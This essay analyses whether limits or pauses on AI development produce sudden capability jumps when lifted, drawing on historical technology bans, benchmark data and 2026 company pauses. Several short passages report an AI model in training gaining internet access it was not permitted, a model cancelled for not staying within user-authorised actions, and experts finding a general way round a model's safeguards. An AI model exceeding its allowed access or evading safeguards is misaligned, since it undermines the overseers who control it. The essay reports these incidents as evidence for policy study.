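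Gradualists can also point out that governments often loosen rules in steps and that companies find ways around them in the meantime. Both make the jump smaller when a limit is lifted. If developers gradually learn to get the forbidden results by permitted methods, they have less to gain when the rule ends. But these workarounds also reduce the delay, so a limit that everyone evades produces neither a delay nor a jump.

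Slowing the whole field without stopping it avoids part of this difficulty. If every developer had to take two years to make what is now one year's progress, each system would still follow a slightly worse version, and people would have twice as long with that version. Unused chips could still accumulate under such a rule, so how it ended would still matter. But while it lasted, researchers and the public would keep encountering new systems one at a time, which they would not do during a complete halt.

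### Two gradualist views of limits

People who expect gradual progress can therefore oppose limits for quite different reasons. Some value continuity and think limits would destroy it by succeeding in holding AI back, at least for a while. Altman's argument for using up spare compute early and Christiano's argument about holding back RLHF are both of this kind.

Others think limits hardly matter, because the pace of progress depends on the technology and rivals fill any gap that one company's pause leaves. On this view, a limit is unlikely to cause a jump, but there is also little reason to impose one.

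These objections can't both apply at full strength to the same limit. If outsiders advance quickly during a pause, they make most of the progress that would otherwise have come in a rush afterwards. A large overhang can build up only if the pause holds nearly everyone back, in which case it has gained some time. Belrose, for example, warns both that some countries would stay out of a pause and that better chips would cause a jump when it ended. Both could happen, but the countries that stayed out would be using the better chips all along, so the jump would mostly consist of the paused countries catching up with them.

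Someone can consistently hold the first view about a worldwide treaty and the second about a single company's promise. Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks is much closer to the second case. Even if every other developer had stopped for the same six weeks, only six weeks of progress would have built up to be released afterward. But if a treaty lasted ten years and covered nearly all the world's chips, a gradualist who values continuity would have good reason to ask, before anyone signs it, how it is supposed to end.

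## What happened when limits were lifted

Nobody has yet imposed a long limit on the whole field of AI, so nobody has seen what happens when one is lifted. The closest evidence comes from interruptions to other technologies, and from the shorter and narrower limits that AI companies placed on their own models in 2026.

### Interruptions to other technologies

In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger looked for technologies that stopped improving for an outside reason, such as a war or a ban, while one of their main inputs kept improving. Chips are a main input for AI, and engines are one for fast cars. If a technology then improved unusually quickly until it was back on its old trend, it would be a precedent for overhang.

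Heninger went through several hundred graphs from the 21 areas in AI Impacts' study of discontinuities and from the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly record how a product's cost and output changed over time. When a graph showed a pause and then a recovery, Heninger investigated what had caused them. Heninger also considered products that governments had banned and then fully legalised.

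Only one case combined an outside interruption with faster progress afterwards. The world land speed record barely rose between 1939, when the Second World War diverted industry to other work, and 1963. Engines kept improving in the meantime as engineers developed jets for military aircraft, but private buyers couldn't easily get a jet engine until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record for the first time. The record then rose extremely fast for two years before stalling again just short of its pre-war trend.

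This shows that starting to use a previously unused input can produce a sudden recovery. But even the most expensive record-breaking cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and hardly anyone depended on the result. Heninger suspects that if fast cars had mattered more, somebody would have fitted one with a jet engine earlier and the record would have risen more smoothly.

Optical cables fit the expected shape better. Their performance rose steadily, paused, then climbed quickly back to trend. The pause came because one new generation of cables needed three changes to work at the same time, whereas most needed only one. Particle accelerators also alternated between slow and fast progress, as physicists exhausted one design and moved to another. No rule or war caused these slowdowns, so they are not evidence about how limits end, though the cables do show that a delayed technology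 can return fully to its earlier trend.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, while industrial methods improved and other countries kept producing it. If an overhang had built up, alcohol should have been cheaper after the ban. Heninger couldn't find comparable prices, but Americans drank less just after the ban than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in costs. The Great Depression may explain some of the decrease.

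Bans also rarely end completely. In 1974 the American National Academy of Sciences halted experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. A conference at Asilomar in California replaced the halt with strict guidelines the following year. Regulators have since relaxed some of these, but the rules are still tighter than before the halt. Heninger thinks this is typical, because the coalition that won a ban still exists when the ban is due to expire, and the industry that opposes it has less money and influence. A ban also drives away investors and skilled staff, and the staff take longer to come back.

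Heninger uses nuclear power to show how little of the lost progress people usually expect to recover. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. People who want looser rules hope to make reactors about ten times cheaper, which would return costs to their 1960s level. If the earlier trend had continued, reactors would now be a million times cheaper. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the trend comes from only four years of data, and Heninger concedes that costs probably wouldn't have followed it for long.

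Heninger concludes that AI progress would probably resume at a similar or slower rate after a ban, if the ban ended at all, but that overhang is still plausible enough to consider. The conclusion would be stronger with a count of the cases that could have shown an overhang. Many of the graphs had pauses followed by similar or slower growth, but Heninger doesn't say how many of those pauses had an outside cause, or how often the main input kept improving. Only one partial recovery in fifty such cases would be strong evidence against overhang, while one in three would hardly be evidence either way.

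### What counts as catch-up

Heninger summarized *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* as "No", but some commenters thought the examples didn't support that. One asked why land speed records didn't count, and would have preferred a summary like "none matched, and one barely did". Another thought all the examples looked like good cases of overhang. Heninger replied that they only resembled it, and that the hundreds of graphs left out of the essay looked nothing like it.

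Part of the disagreement is about how complete a recovery has to be to count as overhang. Heninger looked for a return to the old trend. One reader argued that overhang doesn't require this, because a paused technology always stays behind where it would otherwise have been. In the earlier example of a two-year cap on compute, a laboratory that closes only half the gap stays well behind, but its compute still grows at four times the usual rate. By Heninger's standard this would be a partial match at best, but people who worry about whether safety tests and laws can keep up would still call it a jump.

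A third reader thinks nuclear power has an overhang of designs, since engineers have developed several generations of better reactors that hardly anybody has built. If governments relaxed the rules, this reader would expect progress to speed up over many years, with slow growth while the industry rebuilt itself, then faster growth, but not a full return to trend.

Between the world wars, the Washington Naval Treaty largely stopped the construction of new battleships until it ended in 1936, while aircraft kept improving. By one reader's count, the United States entered the Second World War with seven full-sized aircraft carriers and one smaller escort carrier, then built 27 full-sized carriers and 114 escort carriers. If an escort carrier counts as 30% of a full-sized one, the new ships were equivalent to about 61 full-sized carriers, more than eight times the original fleet.

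Heninger checked this example and found figures that seemed to show a burst of shipbuilding for the American navy, and perhaps the Italian one, but not for the other great powers. Bean, who writes about naval history, then persuaded Heninger that the figures were unreliable because they didn't separate warships from support ships and seemed to be wrong by a factor of ten in places. Another objection in the comments was that the United States built so many carriers because it was at war, and that without the treaties or the war it would not have had more than 30 full-sized carriers by 1945.

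The dates support this objection. The treaty ended in 1936, but the great expansion came after the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, so the end of the limit wasn't enough to cause it. But a war or the fear of one is also a likely reason for an AI treaty to collapse, and governments would then increase their spending just as the limit disappeared. The naval example is evidence of how fast a country can build once it has both permission and an urgent reason, but it is poor evidence that lifting a limit is enough to release stored progress suddenly.

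Some readers questioned whether the cause of a pause matters. One pointed out that inventors knew the principle of the steam engine for about two thousand years before mathematics, metalworking and wealth had advanced enough to make it practical, and that progress was rapid once the last obstacle was removed. The reader saw no reason for growth to behave differently when the last obstacle is a law. Heninger regards legal limits and obstacles of this earlier kind as different mechanisms.

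The reader is right that stored inputs can speed up a recovery whatever caused the delay. But a ban, unlike some technical obstacles, can also reduce the supply of inputs. Racing cars made up almost none of the market for jet engines, so a halt in record attempts didn't slow the development of engines. AI makes up a much larger share of the market for chips, so a ban on AI could slow the development of chips. A reader of AI Impacts still expects more overhang in AI than in other technologies, because most technologies depend mainly on research into the technology itself, which a pause stops, while AI may depend mainly on compute.

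Expired patents might provide a cleaner test, as another reader suggested. When the patent on an important input runs out and its price falls, researchers can check whether the products that use it suddenly improve or become more common. People know the expiry date in advance, and it doesn't usually coincide with a war.

### One model with two set-ups

Keeping the model the same makes it easier to measure how much a restriction hides. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports such a comparison from September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. People can solve all the games.

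ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, gave it to OpenAI's new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, using two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. With the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The other harness uses OpenAI's features for managing context, the information a model has available as it works. These features preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condense long conversations so that it can reuse earlier work.

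| Reasoning effort | Score with the standard harness | Score with OpenAI's context management |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With no further training, Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when it used OpenAI's context management features. At high effort, the test cost $18,817 with the features and $40,705 without them. Even with reasoning switched off, Astra scored higher with the features than it did at maximum effort without them.

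People can easily misread these scores as a measure of progress over time. As The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous flagship, had scored with the standard harness. Of the difference of about 92 percentage points, 55 were Astra's lead over Sol with the standard harness, and the change of harness added the other 37. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already described a similar effect for Sol in July.

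The comparison shows that restricting a model's memory may hide much of what it can do, and that removing the restriction can reveal the rest immediately. A regulator who tests a model without its usual memory or tools could therefore approve a model that is much more capable than it appeared in the test.

But no rule had prevented people from using these features, and no progress had built up while they were switched off. The effect may also be smaller elsewhere, since remembering earlier moves is essential in a long game with hidden rules but may matter less in other work. ARC Prize cautions that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

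### Models released in stages

In spring 2026 Anthropic restricted access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, the first Mythos-class model available to the public (Miller, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Sets New AI Benchmark Over OpenAI*). If the restriction had held back the best AI the public could use, the capability of the best public model should have jumped in June.

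As a rough check, Epoch AI finds that the highest score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. The table lists the models that set records in 2026 up to early September. Epoch AI's trend data include the first four models, and it scored GPT-6 Astra separately in September.

| Release date in 2026 | Model | Score | Score expected from the trend |
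|---|---|---|---|
| 5 February | GPT-5.3 Codex | 156.2 | 157.1 |
| 5 March | GPT-5.4 Pro | 158.6 | 158.2 |
| 23 April | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| 9 June | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 165.3 |

Fable 5 scored half a point above the trend and less than a point above GPT-5.5 Pro, which had come out 47 days earlier. Ordinary progress over 47 days would have been 1.8 points. On this measure, the top score among publicly available AIs did not jump when Anthropic released Fable 5.

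Competition is the most likely reason. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reported in April that GPT-5.5 seemed only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out cyberattacks. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public anyway and trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The limit on Mythos therefore applied to one developer with a close rival. The earlier comparison of one developer with the whole field predicts little stored progress in that situation.

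Anthropic's customers saw something closer to a jump. Claude Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, scored 157.7. Fable 5 came out 12 days later and scored 4.8 points higher, a gain that usually takes about four months. The scores are uncertain enough that the true difference could be much smaller or larger.

The restriction may even have made progress look smoother to the public. Amodei said that Anthropic had held Mythos back since February. If a model as good as Fable 5 had come out on 26 February, it would have scored 4.5 points above the trend, just outside the range in which Epoch AI would expect 90% of new record-holders to fall. But Epoch AI's table has no score for Mythos Preview, and Fable 5 may be better than anything Anthropic had in February.

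A general index can also miss a sudden change in one ability or its effects. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after Claude Mythos, and signs that AI was finding such flaws on a large scale. AI's effects on computer security may therefore have jumped even though the index didn't.

Government clearance made no visible difference to the record either. Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity* reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July after the American government cleared it. The best version, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 161.1, slightly below Fable 5.

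OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages, starting with some cybersecurity customers on 3 September, with other paying customers to follow, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. Its score of 167 on Epoch AI's index was 1.7 points above the trend, well within the expected range of about 162 to 171.

Some individual tests show much steeper progress. Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, compared with 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol 7.8%. The two models came out eight weeks apart. ARC Prize describes Astra as a "step-function change" in what leading models can do. If most tasks in a test need about the same level of ability, scores stay low until models approach that level and then rise quickly. An index that combines tests of different difficulty rises more evenly. Whether Astra was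 a jump therefore depends on whether one cares about a particular skill or general ability.

OpenAI withheld some of Astra's cybersecurity functions from the public. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* reports that, without its usual safeguards, Astra scored 100% on a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The public version can review code for weaknesses but refuses more advanced requests. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, also reached OpenAI's "critical" level of cybersecurity ability and has strong safeguards.

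These restrictions are still in place, so Astra provides no evidence of what happens when they end. If OpenAI removed them all at once, people who can now use the model only for defensive work could also use it for attacks. Somebody might also find a way around the refusals. The AI Security Institute's experts took six hours to find a method that worked against GPT-5.5's safeguards generally, though OpenAI says it has since dealt with the problem. Some access limits in 2026 ended through unplanned breaches, which makes a sudden ending more plausible for this kind of limit.

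Release dates can also create apparent jumps. In October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which looked like a large improvement on Gemini 4 Argon, announced only two weeks earlier. Zvi complained in *AI #192* that nobody outside Google could use Carbon yet. The two-week gap between the announcements therefore doesn't show how quickly Google's models improved.

### The pauses of 2026

AI companies also paused some of their own work in 2026. After a security breach in July at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI paused some model development for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had spent several weeks without some of its riskier training environments, which are simulated settings where models practise tasks.

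OpenAI paused again in September, after a model in training gained internet access it wasn't supposed to have. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most powerful models, and stopped running them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began.

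The September pause ended much as Heninger would expect. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI now intends to train its most advanced models without internet access until it has adequate safeguards. OpenAI replaced a temporary limit on capability with a limit on access, just as the scientists at Asilomar replaced a halt with guidelines.

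Heninger's argument about investors fits these events less well. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reported that OpenAI was raising money in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Investors had not abandoned the company after two pauses, though they might react differently to a ban that could last for years.

In late September OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not stay reliably enough within what users had authorised. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. The new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work and 9 percentage points higher on a test of scientific work, at less than a third of the cost in both cases, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

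These are solid gains for ten or eleven weeks, but they come from tests that OpenAI chose to publicise. Zvi notes in *AI #195* that the new model only matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch AI's index. In *AI #197*, he judged the new model more intelligent than its predecessor but worse in many practical ways. None of this looks like a sudden release of progress that had built up under the limits.

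The index is harder to interpret for the summer. No model in Epoch AI's table beat Fable 5 between 9 June and the middle of August, and then GPT-6 Astra scored 4.5 points higher at the start of September. The gap began weeks before OpenAI's pause, although the pattern resembles a pause followed by catch-up. Similar gaps had occurred before. In 2024 the top score did not change for 96 days between OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 models, then rose by 6 points in one step. Astra's knowledge cutoff is 30 April, which suggests that its training was well under way before the summer.

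The pauses were too short for the index to show their effects. At 14 points a year, the index rises about half a point in two weeks and 0.4 points in 11 days. Epoch AI's 90% range for Fable 5's score alone spans more than six points. Even if every developer had stopped for two weeks and then caught up instantly, nobody could have distinguished the result from ordinary variation.

Little compute could have built up either. If a company's compute grows fourfold a year, it has only about 5.5% more after two weeks. OpenAI also kept many of its chips busy during the September pause. It used a vast amount of computing power to run AI agents that searched its own training systems for weaknesses, according to Business Standard.

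The pauses in 2026 were much too short and narrow to provide a useful test. They affected individual companies, often only part of their work, and lasted a few weeks at most. In early September, the bottom of Epoch AI's expected range was 3.3 points below the trend. At the usual rate of progress, the record would fall that far behind after about 12 weeks without any progress by any leading developer. A shorter pause would not be enough to start judging whether progress afterwards was unusually fast.

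Even a longer pause might be hard to see from outside, because it would affect unreleased models first. The effect of a future pause would be much easier to measure if companies regularly published dated scores for their internal models. OpenAI has published the perplexity of its base models (the versions that come straight out of pretraining) over time. If other companies did the same, outsiders could check whether perplexity improved unusually quickly after a pause, without waiting for a product release.
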